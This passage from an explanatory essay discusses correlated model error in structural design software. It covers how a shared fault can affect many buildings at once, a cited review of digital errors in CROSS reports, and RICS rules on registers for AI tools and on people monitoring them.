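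Suppose 1,000 buildings each have a 0.1% chance of failing because of model error. On average, one will fail. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more failures is about one in nine million. If all 1,000 designs depend on the same error, there is a 0.1% chance that they all fail. Real cases would be between these extremes, because a shared error does most harm in buildings that are heavily loaded and have little safety margin.

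A resistance factor does not deal well with an error shared by many buildings. Its calibration treats model error as scatter between specimens, some stronger than predicted and some weaker. If a software update makes every strength prediction 15% too high, the factor still gives each building some protection, but the error reduces the safety margin in all of them at once.

*Digital reflections* (Lockhart, 2026) describes a review by the Institution of Structural Engineers of more than 900 reports to CROSS, a confidential scheme for structural safety concerns. Digital processes were involved in 43% of the reports, including calculation errors in 22% and errors in building information models in 13%. These are shares of voluntarily reported concerns, so they do not give a failure rate, and the summary does not count machine learning separately. Lockhart adds that engineers are adopting digital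 tools quickly but often lack structured guidance.

A fault in a shared model is easier to correct than many separate mistakes. Once somebody finds it, a single correction prevents it in all future designs, and engineers can recheck existing designs if they know which ones used the model. Surveyors' rules are a possible example to follow. RICS's *Key elements of the professional standard* requires firms to keep a written register to help them manage the risks of AI, to set out who is liable for its use, and to state how people will monitor it, for example by checking samples of its output.

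A useful register for structural surrogates would record, for each project, the model's version, its training data, the optimiser's settings and the result of the re-analysis. If the supplier later discovered that one version underestimates sag by 8%, the firm could list every affected beam that same day, instead of searching old project files that might not show which version had sized which beam.
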